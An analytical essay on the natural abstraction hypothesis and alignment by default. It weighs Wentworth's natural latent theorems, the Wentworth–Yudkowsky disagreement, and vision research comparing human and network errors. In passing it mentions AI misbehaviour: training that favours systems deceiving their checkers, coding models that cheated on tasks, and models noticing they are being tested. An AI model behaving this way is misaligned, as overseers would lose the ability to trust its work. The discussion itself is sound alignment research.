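Suppose a cable carries a one-million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that it works, so the output Y equals the input X. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and Y is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Under Alice's distribution, X is very nearly a natural latent, because input and output both contain the message. Under Bob's distribution, input and output are almost independent, so a constant is very nearly a natural latent.

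The standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Between these two agents' predictions, it is only about 50 bits in either direction, because 50 bits of evidence would move either agent to the other's view. Yet their latents differ by a million bits. So no theorem can guarantee that two agents have similar natural latents whenever the KL divergence between their predictions is small relative to the size of the system.

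It is less clear how often this would happen in practice. Alice and Bob make opposite predictions about nearly every message, so "approximate agreement" hardly describes their case. If the cable stays the same, a single message would settle their dispute. A person and a network that have both seen millions of ordinary scenes are unlikely to disagree in this way about common objects, but they might disagree about rare situations, where neither has much evidence.

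Wentworth and Lorell later found a partial remedy. They construct a particular latent by resampling each variable given all the others, and prove a bound on how much this latent can change between two similar distributions. The bound weakens as the number of variables grows, so it is most useful for systems divided into a few large parts. The result gives some reason to expect that translation still works when the agents' distributions differ slightly, but it doesn't extend the 2025 guarantee to arbitrary pairs of mediators the agents might use.

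### Finding the translation

A translation may exist but be impractical to find. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan raised this objection to Wentworth's earlier results. Information theory measures how much information a variable contains, not how hard that information is to extract. Their example is a one-way permutation, a scrambling function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, but in practice nobody can read it. Wentworth agreed that this was a real gap.

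The 2025 theorems have the same gap. Machine C in the table contains the person's concept of shape, but only as the product of two variables. A researcher who fitted a weighted sum of the machine's four variables would find no correlation with shape. Multiplying every pair of variables would find shape in this small case, but a large network has far too many combinations to search without guidance.

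Another theorem does guarantee a simple translation, under stricter conditions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers networks that turn an input x into a vector f(x), assign each possible output y a vector g(y), and give y a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Many classifiers and language models have this form. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then the input vectors f(x) of one and f′(x) of the other are related by f(x) = A f′(x) for some fixed matrix A. Ordinary linear regression can find A.

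But Nielsen and colleagues prove that this conclusion can fail completely when the probabilities are merely close in KL divergence. Both networks might be nearly certain that each cat is a cat, while one places its cats next to dogs and the other places them next to trucks. If several classes are rearranged this way, no single matrix can convert one representation into the other. As the networks become more certain, the divergence between their predictions shrinks towards zero, but their representations stay just as different. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, some networks with similar accuracy had substantially different representations.

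This undermines the idea that nearly perfect training must produce the same geometry. It is less of a problem for translatability, because a more flexible translation could handle each cluster separately. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between distributions and prove that when two models' distributions are close by this measure, their representations are similar. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks had closer distributions by this measure and more similar representations.

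### Whether trained networks satisfy the conditions

Wentworth and Lorell's agents are ideal Bayesian reasoners whose latents explain all the dependence between two observations. A vision network trained to label photographs has a much narrower task. If texture is enough to produce the right label, training doesn't force the last layers to keep anything else the patches share. Such a network could resemble the machine that tracked only T. The conventional networks that rely heavily on texture may be partial examples, although they probably keep some information about shape.

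Early layers are more likely to mediate, because they retain most of the picture. But the theorem adds little when a layer mediates for this reason, since the pixels of a single patch also mediate and also determine every redundant human concept. Knowing that someone could in principle compute "dog" from those pixels doesn't make it easier to build a dog detector. The guarantee is most useful for a latent that has discarded most of the detail and still mediates.

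Networks trained to predict one part of a scene from another fit the theory better. To predict perfectly, a network must keep all the information in the visible part that is relevant to the hidden part. If the visible part reveals a redundant concept, the hidden part contains that concept too, so the network must keep it. But real training is imperfect, and losing a one-bit concept raises the average prediction error very little.

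Researchers could measure how far a layer falls short by estimating how much information two patches still share given the layer's activations. This is hard to do for large images, and the error would have to be small relative to the concept of interest, not just the whole image. Erik and colleagues complained in 2023 that the wider research programme had produced no major experiments in the almost two years since Wentworth announced it. Wentworth replied that the few experiments so far had been simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits, and that getting the theory right came first.

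### Older objections to the mathematics

Some early criticism no longer applies. Erik and colleagues objected that Wentworth's first theorems described what happens at an infinite distance, whereas useful abstractions operate at finite ones. For example, the speed of a rotating gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who had independently pursued a similar idea, similarly objected that one of Wentworth's main theorems held only for an infinite collection of variables, so it did not apply to finite collections such as the world's windows. The 2025 theorems avoid both problems because they need only two observations and give explicit bounds on the errors.

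Natural latents still depend on how people divide up the world. Erik and colleagues describe two particles that are always on the same side of a line. If X₁ and X₂ are the particles' positions, either one reveals which side both particles are on, so that fact is redundant. But a physicist could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. If these two quantities are independent, nothing is redundant and the natural latent is a constant. Wentworth answers that physical influence is local, which makes it natural to divide the world into regions of space and time. That works well for patches of an image, but Erik and colleagues doubted that it rules out every reasonable alternative, since physicists routinely use centres of mass.

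Soares also thought that the mathematics assumed too much of what it was meant to explain. An earlier theorem of Wentworth's assumed that a short summary exists and derived the form that the probabilities must take. Soares wanted to know why the world has such summaries. The same objection applies to the 2025 theorems, which prove what follows if a natural latent exists but don't predict which parts of the world have one.

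Soares's strongest doubt is about human-compatibility. A definition loose enough to include windows might admit a very large number of natural abstractions, and which of them a mind uses could depend on its design, training and goals. The theorems only partly resolve this doubt. If a machine's latent mediates between parts of the data, it must contain every human concept that is redundant across those parts. But the theorems don't guarantee that the machine uses those concepts, or that they have a simple form among everything else the latent contains.

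## The argument from machine-only convergence, premise by premise

The pessimistic argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Vision networks share an attractor.
2. Human vision lies outside it.
3. If machines diverge from people in vision, they probably diverge from people in concepts.
4. Alignment by default requires systems to form concepts that people share.
5. So anyone who hopes for alignment by default should be less confident of it.

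The conclusion is only that confidence in the natural abstraction hypothesis should fall, and even weak support for the premises would lower it slightly. Most of the disagreement is about how far it should fall.

### Whether the machines leave people out

The studies of shared mistakes support the first two premises, at least for older networks and altered pictures. The studies of universal dimensions suggest the opposite. An optimist can reply that networks share a core with people, and that much of what separates a network from people also separates it from other networks.

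If that is right, it counts in favour of human-compatibility, but it doesn't refute the argument. If premise 1 is false because each network departs from human vision in its own direction, machine vision still differs from human vision, and the convergence claim becomes doubtful too. A pessimist could drop the attractor and argue only from the gap between machines and people. That would mean giving up only the prediction that better training won't close the gap.

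### From seeing differently to thinking differently

Premise 3 conflates perceptual strategies, similarity judgments and concepts. A perceptual strategy is the set of cues a system uses to reach an answer. A similarity judgment is an assessment of which things are alike. A concept is the category a system picks out and what it expects of the things in it. The vision experiments mostly measured strategies and similarity judgments.

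Two people can sort tomatoes using different cues and still mean the same thing by "ripe". One goes by colour, while the other can't tell red from green and goes by softness and smell. They will often disagree about which two of three tomatoes look most alike, and they will make different mistakes. If each misjudges 10 tomatoes in 100, and they never misjudge the same one, they agree on 80 tomatoes. That is slightly fewer than the 82 expected by chance, so their error consistency is (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. Yet both expect a ripe tomato to taste sweet and to rot within days, and either will admit a mistake after biting into a sour one.

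"Ripe" is also a good example of an abstraction in Wentworth's sense, since it helps predict distant things, such as how the kitchen will smell next week. Several cues reveal it, much as the redundancy condition on natural latents requires, so observers with different senses can infer the same natural latent from different cues. For concepts like this, the fact that two observers use different cues is weak evidence that their concepts differ.

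The analogy is limited because both sorters can taste the tomato, and a network that has only learned to label photographs has nothing comparable. When it labels a cat with an elephant's skin texture an elephant, it has learned nothing else about cats that could show it merely misread the picture. A narrow classifier's concept of a cat may be almost entirely its strategy for labeling pictures.

A good test of premise 3 would be whether a system corrects itself when given a different kind of evidence. A person who learns that a tomato is made of wax stops calling it ripe, however red it is. Researchers could tell a vision-language model that the elephant texture is a printed costume and then ask whether the animal inside is likely to purr. A model that answers correctly has a usable concept of a cat, even if its first guess relied on texture.

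Differences in similarity judgment are harder to dismiss, because they affect what a system learns from a few examples. A commenter on *Alignment By Default* imagines a stranger who speaks another language and points to two power outlets. You would assume the stranger means power outlets, although "places one should avoid touching with a screwdriver" fits just as well. The commenter regards naturalness as a matter of degree, because people can form the concept "head or thumb but no other body part", but many other concepts would come to mind first.

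Two systems could therefore have all the same concepts and still generalise differently. Suppose one gives most weight to shape and the other to texture. A teacher shows each of them a smooth ball and calls it a "dax". The first will probably apply the word to a rough ball, and the second to a smooth cube. Either could learn the teacher's meaning from more examples, but the teacher and the system may both fail to detect that more are needed.

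So the third premise is weak if it means that machines lack human concepts, but stronger if it means that a few human examples will lead a machine to a different concept from the one people intended. The second reading is enough to worry anyone who hopes alignment will happen without special effort.

### Wentworth's two steps

Whether alignment by default needs human concepts depends on how it is supposed to work. Wentworth gave the most explicit account in August 2020, with two steps and a rough probability for each.

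The first premise is that a system trained only to predict will end up with a simple embedding of human values, meaning that a few neurons or a direction in its activity correspond to them. Wentworth argues that such systems will represent "human" as a natural abstraction for the same reason they will represent "tree" as one, and that values are part of the "human" abstraction, as a branching pattern is part of the "tree" abstraction. He put the chance of a simple embedding at about 70%.

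The second step is that later training makes use of that embedding. Developers train the system on data about what people want, and such data are always an imperfect proxy. Suppose people rate an answer higher if it helps, but also if it sounds confident. If the ratings are very precise, the system scores best by modelling the raters, including their bias toward confident answers. If the ratings are noisy, that bias may be too faint to detect, and the system's existing model of what people value may then predict the ratings as well as anything else it can find. In Wentworth's phrase, the system uses human values "as a proxy for our proxy".

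The data therefore have to be good enough to pick out human values but too poor to reveal how people collected them. Wentworth conceded that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. Assuming the first step, he put the chance of success at 10–20%. He thought the most likely failure was deception, by which he meant that training favours a system that looks right to the people checking it, whether or not the system intends to deceive them.

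Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives between 7% and 14%, which he rounded to about 10%. He put the long-term figure at perhaps half that, because the first aligned system would have to help align its successors, and its makers could not be sure it was aligned.

Evidence from vision bears mainly on the first step. The second step is much less likely to succeed, so even if we were certain of the first, the overall probability would rise only to between 10% and 20%.

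### What Wentworth later changed

Wentworth is confident that the inputs to human values, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He is much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the concept "tree" does. He has since said that nearly everyone he talked to about the essay missed this distinction.

In a later comment, he said that the 70% was for the inputs to values together with the natural abstraction hypothesis, and that he would now put it at 85% or more. However, the 2020 essay gives 70% as the probability of a simple embedding of human values. The higher figure is therefore for a narrower claim, so putting it into the original calculation would not show that he had become more optimistic about the whole path.

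The inputs could still be enough if values have a short description in terms of them. Wentworth says alignment by default requires only that human values, even though they aren't a tidy utility function, add little complexity to a system that has already learned many natural abstractions. A review posted under the essay puts this in terms of learning theory. A description of L bits singles out one of 2ᴸ possibilities, and each yes-or-no label can at best halve the possibilities that remain, so a learner needs roughly L labels. To use invented numbers, if describing human values takes a million bits in terms of raw observations but a thousand in terms of concepts the system already has, learning those concepts first would cut the labels needed from roughly a million to roughly a thousand.

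This also gives a way to measure the harm from divergence. If machines organise the world differently from humans, describing human values in their terms might take 10,000 bits instead of 1,000. Machines could still learn the values, but people would have to supply ten times as much good data, and "by default" they might not.

Wentworth also seems to have lost interest in the second step. In 2024 he wrote that he doesn't expect the usual kind of training to point an AI robustly in any direction its builders intend, and that his hopes mostly lie elsewhere. He gave no new probability, but this view is hard to reconcile with much optimism about alignment by default.

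### How far confidence should fall

A calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of scale. Let H be the human-compatibility claim, and let D be the finding that machines converge with one another but not with people. Start with a credence of 70% in H. Suppose D has a probability of 0.4 if H is true and 0.8 if H is false. Then

P(H | D) = (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 0.54.

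If the second of Wentworth's steps has a 15% chance, the chance of the whole path falls from 10.5% to about 8%. The drop is nearly a quarter of the original chance, but only about two and a half percentage points.

The result depends on the two likelihoods. With the same starting credence:

| Chance of D if H is true | Chance of D if H is false | Credence in H after D | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
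| 0.7 | 0.8 | 67% | 10.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 54% | 8.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 23% | 3.4% |

The first row fits the view that ordinary facts about training or data would probably produce the pattern even if human concepts were natural. The last row fits the view that human-compatibility almost rules the pattern out. To choose between them, we need to explain why the networks diverge from humans. Agreement among many networks is also weaker evidence when they share training, because their results are not independent.

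The calculation assumes that D is certain, which it isn't. If learning D lowers the credence in H, then learning that D is false must raise it, in this case to 87.5%. Someone who thinks D is 70% likely after reading the evidence should take a weighted average, 0.7 × 54% + 0.3 × 87.5%, or about 64%. The whole path then has a 9.6% chance. These numbers imply a prior probability of 52% for D, so anyone who now thinks D is less likely than that should become more confident in H.

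It also treats H and the first step as the same thing. Wentworth didn't, since he thought networks might well have simple embeddings of human values even if natural abstraction turned out to be the wrong way to think about the subject. Suppose a simple embedding has an 85% chance if H is true and a 35% chance if H is false. The first step still starts at 70%, but after D it falls only to 62%, and the whole path falls to 9.3%. The weaker the connection between human-compatibility and the first step, the less we can learn from vision about alignment by default.

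### Whether alignment needs human concepts at all

One of several direct objections to premise 4 is that a system might learn human concepts from human language, whether or not those concepts are natural. The commenter with the power outlets argues that if "human values" means what people ordinarily mean by the phrase, we don't need the natural abstraction hypothesis, because a model that learns from text will form a matching concept. The same commenter doubts that this concept would make a good goal. People use the phrase in contradictory ways, and a system that maximised "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the phrase might produce a lot of showy virtue and little real improvement.

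A system could also have human concepts alongside alien ones. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) notes that an agent needn't have exactly one ontology, or set of basic categories for thinking about the world, since people don't. A physicist can think of a table as furniture at breakfast and as a cloud of particles at work. So finding machine-only concepts in a network doesn't prove that it lacks human ones. But alignment also depends on which ontology the system uses when it plans, and finding a human concept inside it doesn't show which one that is.

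The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a different objection in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He takes seriously the worry that training will produce a mix of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards and then lead to disaster in unfamiliar situations. But he argues that a system's motivations don't have to be especially human-like to be safe, if they produce safe behaviour on the inputs where unsafe behaviour would be dangerous. A system that refuses to copy itself without permission is useful even if its concept of permission is odd, as long as the oddness never matters in practice.

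That is a good reply for systems of intermediate ability, which Carlsmith thinks could help people make later systems safe. It is less convincing for systems that act in situations nobody anticipated, where an odd concept is most likely to give an odd answer. It also sets a lower standard than alignment by default, which requires a system to pursue what people value.

Some recent optimism doesn't rely on natural abstractions. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues from the behaviour of language models, which it describes as really nice and somewhat naive. If we can observe directly that models do what people intend, the geometry of vision networks is less direct evidence. But other observers point to coding models from the same period that cheated on their tasks, and to models that can tell when they are in a test, and conclude that alignment is at least as hard as they had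 thought.

So premise 4 holds for Wentworth's path but not for every route to a safe system.

### Plans that read or target concepts

Divergence could undermine a deliberate plan for alignment more than it undermines the hope that alignment will happen by itself. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, for example, Wentworth proposes to understand abstraction well enough to interpret an AI's internal concepts reliably, look through those concepts for a good goal, and then redirect the AI's search process towards it. He calls this last step "retargeting the search".

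For this to work, a suitable concept must exist inside the AI, have a form simple enough for researchers to find, and keep its meaning when a powerful system optimises for it. A concept that exists only as a complicated function of many variables might meet the first requirement but fail the other two. The plan therefore needs a stronger version of human-compatibility, and machine-only convergence may be particularly strong evidence against that version.

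Extending the invented example shows the effect. Suppose the original 70% consists of a 50% chance that human concepts are present in a simple form and a 20% chance that they are present only in a complicated one. If D has a probability of 0.3 in the simple case and 0.65 in the complicated case, the weighted average is still 0.4, but D lowers the chance of the simple case from 50% to 29%. That is a relative loss of 42%, compared with 23% for human-compatibility as a whole. If the plan had a 60% chance of success in the simple case and none otherwise, its overall chance of success would fall from 30% to 17%. On these numbers, it would still be more likely to succeed than alignment by default, but it would have lost 13 percentage points instead of two or three.

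Researchers who look for a concept and cannot find it at least know that their search failed, but alignment by default may fail without warning.

Machine-only convergence would also be a problem for one of Wentworth's research methods. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) describes a "mind-first" approach, in which researchers train networks with different architectures on images or video, see which internal structures recur, and use those structures to learn about abstractions in the world. If some structures recur only because the systems are all neural networks, researchers using this method will mistake them for features of the world. Comparing the results with human brains or behaviour would help catch the error.

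His "territory-first" approach is safer because it starts from physical systems such as a gas, where only a few quantities remain useful for prediction once the molecules have collided many times. That is true for any observer, and evidence about how networks classify cats could not refute it. But according to the update, the theory of natural latents is much more informative about which information a system must carry than about how the system will represent it. The update lists "What representations are natural?" among the open problems. Most of the evidence of divergence in vision concerns representation, where the theory is least informative.

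### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who predicts that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone, is much more pessimistic than Wentworth. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, an essay from June 2024, Wentworth looks for a single difference in belief that would explain most of their disagreement. His best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth cites a passage in which Yudkowsky calls AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale", with thoughts that would not translate into human ones.

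Wentworth then works out what would follow if no faithful translation of a human concept fit inside a strong AI. The AI couldn't adopt human values as its goal, and it couldn't reliably follow instructions either, because their words would refer to things it couldn't represent. If it wanted to keep humans around, it would preserve whatever met its own alien definition of "human", and might replace us with something that also met the definition but needed fewer resources. Interpretability would yield only loose correlations. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world.

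He admits this is an extreme version. The more realistic worry is that human concepts can be translated into the AI's internal language, but only at great length, so people would need great precision to instil them. Wentworth himself expects most human concepts to have a reasonably short translation, which would make the usual approaches to alignment worth considering again. He gives Yudkowsky's view a 10–20% chance of being basically right.

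Yudkowsky's reply is less extreme than the passage Wentworth cites. He expects an AI's ontology to overlap noticeably with ours for purely predictive concepts, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap for concepts about what one can do with things, and much less for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Whether something is easy depends partly on the mind trying to understand it, and an AI that never experiences effort might instead sort problems by how well seven different methods work on them. He says human values are heavily reflective, and so is corrigibility, the disposition to let people correct or shut down a system.

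A year and a half later, Wentworth agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking the way a person does, but he suggested that "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict people. Another commenter made the same case for human values. Those values depend on what goes on inside people, but so does everything people do, and an efficient model of human behaviour should therefore include them as fairly explicit variables. The commenter added that this gives no reason to expect the AI to share those values.

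This narrows the disagreement considerably. Both men can accept that a strong AI will have a concept of a tree, and that it won't experience effort as we do. They still dispute whether the AI's model of people will contain human values in a compact form that someone could use as a goal. Yudkowsky also worries that current methods can't reliably point an AI at any goal, even if a good translation exists, and he guesses that more of the disagreement is about this. Wentworth doubts it, since he doesn't trust those methods either.

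Good behaviour during training wouldn't show that an AI uses human concepts. Wentworth illustrates this with an imaginary AI that models the world as quantum fields and could predict what people will say without thinking in terms of people. One commenter objects that such an AI could still work out what humans mean by "company" by predicting how they would answer questions about companies. Another responds that this works only while there is a real human to predict. Once the AI acts where nobody is checking, "what a human would accept" has to mean a stand-in it learned earlier, which may have matched real people in every test and still differ from them in new cases. Wentworth doesn't expect a strong AI to work this way, and says he is playing devil's advocate. The example shows only that a capable system could deal with people without using their concepts.

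Evidence from vision does little to decide between Wentworth and Yudkowsky. Recognising objects is close to the predictive end of Yudkowsky's scale, where he expects some overlap, so a human-like core in vision networks would fit both views. If networks lacked even the basic human categories of objects, that would count against Wentworth's view, and it would also go beyond what Yudkowsky's reply predicts. Neither result would be much evidence about reflective concepts, so the likelihoods in the invented example should probably be closer together when the claim is about values instead of objects.

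### Three kinds of agreement

Wentworth and Lorell begin their paper on natural latents by summarizing the evidence that minds converge. People agree with one another well enough for language to work, and babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have done most of the work of finding possible meanings before they hear it. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people can interpret, which is evidence that people and AI systems agree. Work by Huh and colleagues suggests that AI systems also agree with one another, and researchers have joined parts of different networks together. Wentworth and Lorell treat all this as one body of evidence and conclude that convergence is, to a large extent, the default outcome.

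Most of the support for the human-compatibility claim comes from agreement between people and machines. People could understand each other because they share a brain design and a way of life, even if their concepts were peculiar to humans, and machines could likewise agree for reasons peculiar to machines. Without the evidence connecting the two groups, the remaining evidence would be compatible with humans and machines having separate sets of concepts. Agreement within each group would still give the convergence claim some support, but the human-compatibility claim would lose its most direct evidence.

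The findings from vision weaken that connection but don't remove it. A network can make unhuman mistakes on silhouettes and still have variables that people recognise as "food" or "plant". These variables are weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers who look for human concepts may overlook the variables that don't match any. The study of universal dimensions avoided much of this problem by asking people to interpret a broad sample of dimensions. People found a common theme far more often in the dimensions that many networks share. So the link between people and machines looks fairly strong for what the networks share, and much weaker for everything else inside them.

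## Explanation one: people and machines receive different information

A person and a network shown the same photograph receive different information. The eye's optics blur the picture slightly, and the retina and the first stages of the brain lose more of its faint detail. In many experiments the picture also vanishes after a fraction of a second. The network gets the exact value of every pixel. The two could have similar concepts of a cat and still make different mistakes, because they apply those concepts to different evidence. If so, a network given only the information people receive should make mistakes more like people's, without any retraining.

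### What reaches the brain

Networks usually receive images with the same resolution everywhere. The primate eye sees fine detail only in about the central five degrees of its view, and its resolution falls steadily outside that area (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 2018). People compensate by moving their eyes, but they have no time to do so when an image is flashed briefly.

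Even at the centre of view, people miss patterns that are too faint. To measure this, researchers show people gratings (patterns of light and dark stripes) and find the lowest contrast at which they can detect each one. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by that threshold. With unlimited viewing, people are most sensitive to stripes of medium width. As the exposure gets shorter, peak sensitivity shifts towards broader stripes, so a brief flash conveys mostly coarse structure.

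Much of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from experiments that showed people pictures only briefly. In the 2021 benchmark by Geirhos and colleagues, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, and then a noise pattern replaced it to interrupt further processing.

### Blurring the input of an unchanged network

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation on that benchmark in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. They blurred the pictures before giving them to a large version of OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP, without changing its weights. They then compared the network's mistakes with those of the people who had seen the sharp originals.

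A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and σ sets the width of that neighbourhood. It multiplies the contrast of stripes with f cycles per pixel by

exp(−2π²σ²f²).

The best blur had σ = 2.5 pixels. It preserves 95% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 50 pixels, about half in stripes that repeat every 13 pixels, and less than 1% in stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. A filter like this, which passes coarse patterns and removes fine ones, is called a low-pass filter.

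The table gives the results. Shape bias is the number of cue-conflict pictures the observer classified by shape, divided by the number classified by either shape or texture.

| Observer | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen, the earlier best model | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, sharp images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
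| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 73% |

Imagen had been 0.12 short of the agreement between two people, and blurred OpenCLIP was 0.06 short, so blurring halved the gap. Error consistency also rose at first for most of the other networks Wolff and colleagues tested, then fell as the blur got stronger.

Part of the gain in κ could come simply from matching human accuracy. Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human average, and κ can be higher when two observers are equally accurate. But Imagen's accuracy also nearly matched people's, and its κ was only 0.31. Matching average accuracy is therefore not enough to produce a κ of 0.37, although accuracies that match on average could still differ more on particular distortions.

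Another concern is that the researchers found the best blur by trying different strengths on the benchmark itself. They therefore also worked out what people should be able to see in a 200-millisecond flash, using measurements of contrast sensitivity published in 1979. Those measurements used flickering or moving stripes, and a flash is a mixture of many flicker rates. If S(f, ω) is the sensitivity to stripes of spatial frequency f that flicker at rate ω, the sensitivity during a flash of length T is

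S_T(f) = [∫ S(f, ω)² T² sinc²(πωT) dω]^½,

where the sinc term reflects how much of each flicker rate the flash contains. The Gaussian blur that best fits this curve also has a σ of about 2.5 pixels. When Wolff and colleagues used the curve itself as the filter, κ was 0.365. This is the best evidence that blurring works because it imitates human vision, since nobody had fitted the curve to the benchmark.

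The learned filter supports the same conclusion. An optimiser adjusted the filter's strength at each frequency to maximise agreement with people, and it kept mainly the coarse patterns. The filter was trained and tested on the same pictures, so its lead of 0.01 over the simple blur means little, especially given the wide intervals that Klein and colleagues found on this benchmark. The rise from 0.28 to 0.37 is more credible than any ranking of the filters, because it is larger and similar gains appeared in many networks.

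### Imagen and generative training

Before this study, the leading explanation of Imagen's human-like mistakes was its training objective. Imagen learned to generate pictures from text, whereas most vision networks learn to label pictures. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned Imagen into a classifier in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*. They added noise to a test picture and had Imagen reconstruct it once for each category, with a prompt such as "a bad photo of a dog". The model's answer was the category whose reconstruction came closest to the original.

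On the cue-conflict pictures, ordinary classifiers made similar mistakes to one another, while generative models made mistakes closer to people's. This suggested that the classifiers were alike because they had been trained to label pictures. It also gave some support to an old theory that human vision works by modelling how scenes produce images.

Wolff and colleagues pointed out that others had neglected a step in the procedure, shrinking the pictures to 64 × 64 pixels, the only size that the version of Imagen in that test accepts. Shrinking removes fine detail much as blurring does. When the team shrank OpenCLIP's pictures to the same size, its κ rose to 0.35, higher than Imagen's, although OpenCLIP has no generative training.

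The original results fit this account. Jaini and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion at 512 × 512 pixels and Parti at 256 × 256. Their κ with people was 0.26 and 0.23, no better than CLIP's 0.28. Imagen, the only generative model with unusually human mistakes, was also the only one given unusually small pictures. The OpenCLIP experiment shows that low resolution is enough to produce this level of agreement, but it doesn't show that low resolution was the cause in Imagen. Still, generative training is no longer needed to explain the result.

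Shape bias is harder to explain this way. Stable Diffusion scored 93% and Parti 92%, though both used much larger pictures. Jaini and colleagues suspected that the cause was the noise used in diffusion training, in which a model learns to clean up noisy images. They trained and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on pictures with such noise, and its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%. Noise hides fine texture, so adding it may be another way of withholding detail. Wolff and colleagues reached 80% with a similar network just by blurring its test pictures. However, Parti doesn't use diffusion, so its shape bias must have another source, which could be generative training.

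The noise experiment also shows that shape bias can be a misleading measure of similarity to people. The noisy network's shape bias more than tripled, but its κ with people fell from 0.21 to 0.18.

### The part of the gap that remains

How much blurring leaves unexplained depends on the score we compare models against. Two people agree at 0.43 on average, but a model could score higher by failing only where most people fail. Wolff and colleagues calculated the highest possible score by finding the best set of pictures to get right for each possible number of correct answers. The maximum was 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. Blurring closed a little under a quarter of the gap between OpenCLIP's original score and this maximum. A real model is unlikely to reach the maximum, because the calculation uses the human answers themselves, including accidental mistakes. Still, a model that matched 0.43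 could make errors that are more like people's.

Blurring also corrects only part of the difference in the detail that people and networks use, because it removes fine detail but not coarse detail. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), a study of how noise disrupts recognition, reports that people depended on a band of stripe widths one octave wide, meaning that the finest stripes in it are half as wide as the broadest. The band for networks was two to four times wider, and noise both finer and coarser than the human band disrupted networks without affecting people.

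The two accounts don't fully agree. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) places the band of spatial frequencies people rely on at 28 to 56 cycles per image. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the best blur leaves only about 15% of the contrast at the bottom of that band and almost none at the top, so it removes most of what people seemed to rely on in the noise experiments. Differences in picture size and exposure may explain the mismatch, in which case the best blur for one experiment could be wrong for another.

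Shao and colleagues also tried to make networks rely on human-like frequencies by scrambling the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of their training pictures. The networks' representational geometry became at most slightly more like the human brain's. But networks trained to match brain recordings came to rely more on those frequencies without scrambling. The researchers conclude that the shift in frequencies is probably a result of more human-like representations, not their cause. They changed how networks were trained, while Wolff and colleagues changed the input to a network that was already trained, so both findings can be right. But Wolff and colleagues did not compare networks given blurred images with brains, so blurring may make a network's answers more human without making its representations more human.

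### When people have more time

Wolff and colleagues cite evidence that networks already have contrast sensitivity like that of people with unlimited viewing time. They argue that blurring helps because it adapts the network to a brief flash. If so, the gap should be much smaller when people have time to look.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, varied the time directly. People chose between two names for an object that the researchers had rotated into an odd position:

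| Observer | Accuracy on rotated objects |
|---|---|
| People, 40 milliseconds | 69.8% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 88.4% |
| People, unlimited time | 98.9% |
| Five vision networks, on average | 67.1% |

More time widened the gap in accuracy, perhaps partly because people used it to process the picture further. The noise that follows a flash interrupts signals passing back and forth within the brain, so exposure time changes what people do with the information as well as how much of it they get.

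When people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, they were about as accurate as the networks, but the networks agreed significantly more with one another than with people about which pictures were hard. All five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people recognised it from its overall structure. People had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, which networks could do from the markings. The sample is somewhat biased towards agreement among networks, because nearly half of the rotated pictures were ones that another network had failed on. The networks received sharp images, so repeating the test with blurred ones would show whether lost detail explains the difference between people and networks on the jellyfish, the stretcher, or both.

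Judgments of similarity are a clearer problem for the explanation, because people can take their time over them. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* describes the standard odd-one-out task, in which the next trial starts only after a person clicks an answer. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) gave people up to 15 seconds and used pictures that differed at several levels of abstraction. When the three objects came from broadly different categories, networks agreed with people in 36% to 57% of trials, while people agreed with each other in 62%. One network placed lizards near plants and fruit that had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

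People could see those colours and textures but gave them less weight. After further training on judgments from a model that imitated people, the networks agreed with people in 66% to 69% of the same trials. The pictures, and presumably the networks, therefore contained the information needed for human-like groupings. Blurring the pictures might also have helped by hiding some of the texture, but it would have removed information that people had.

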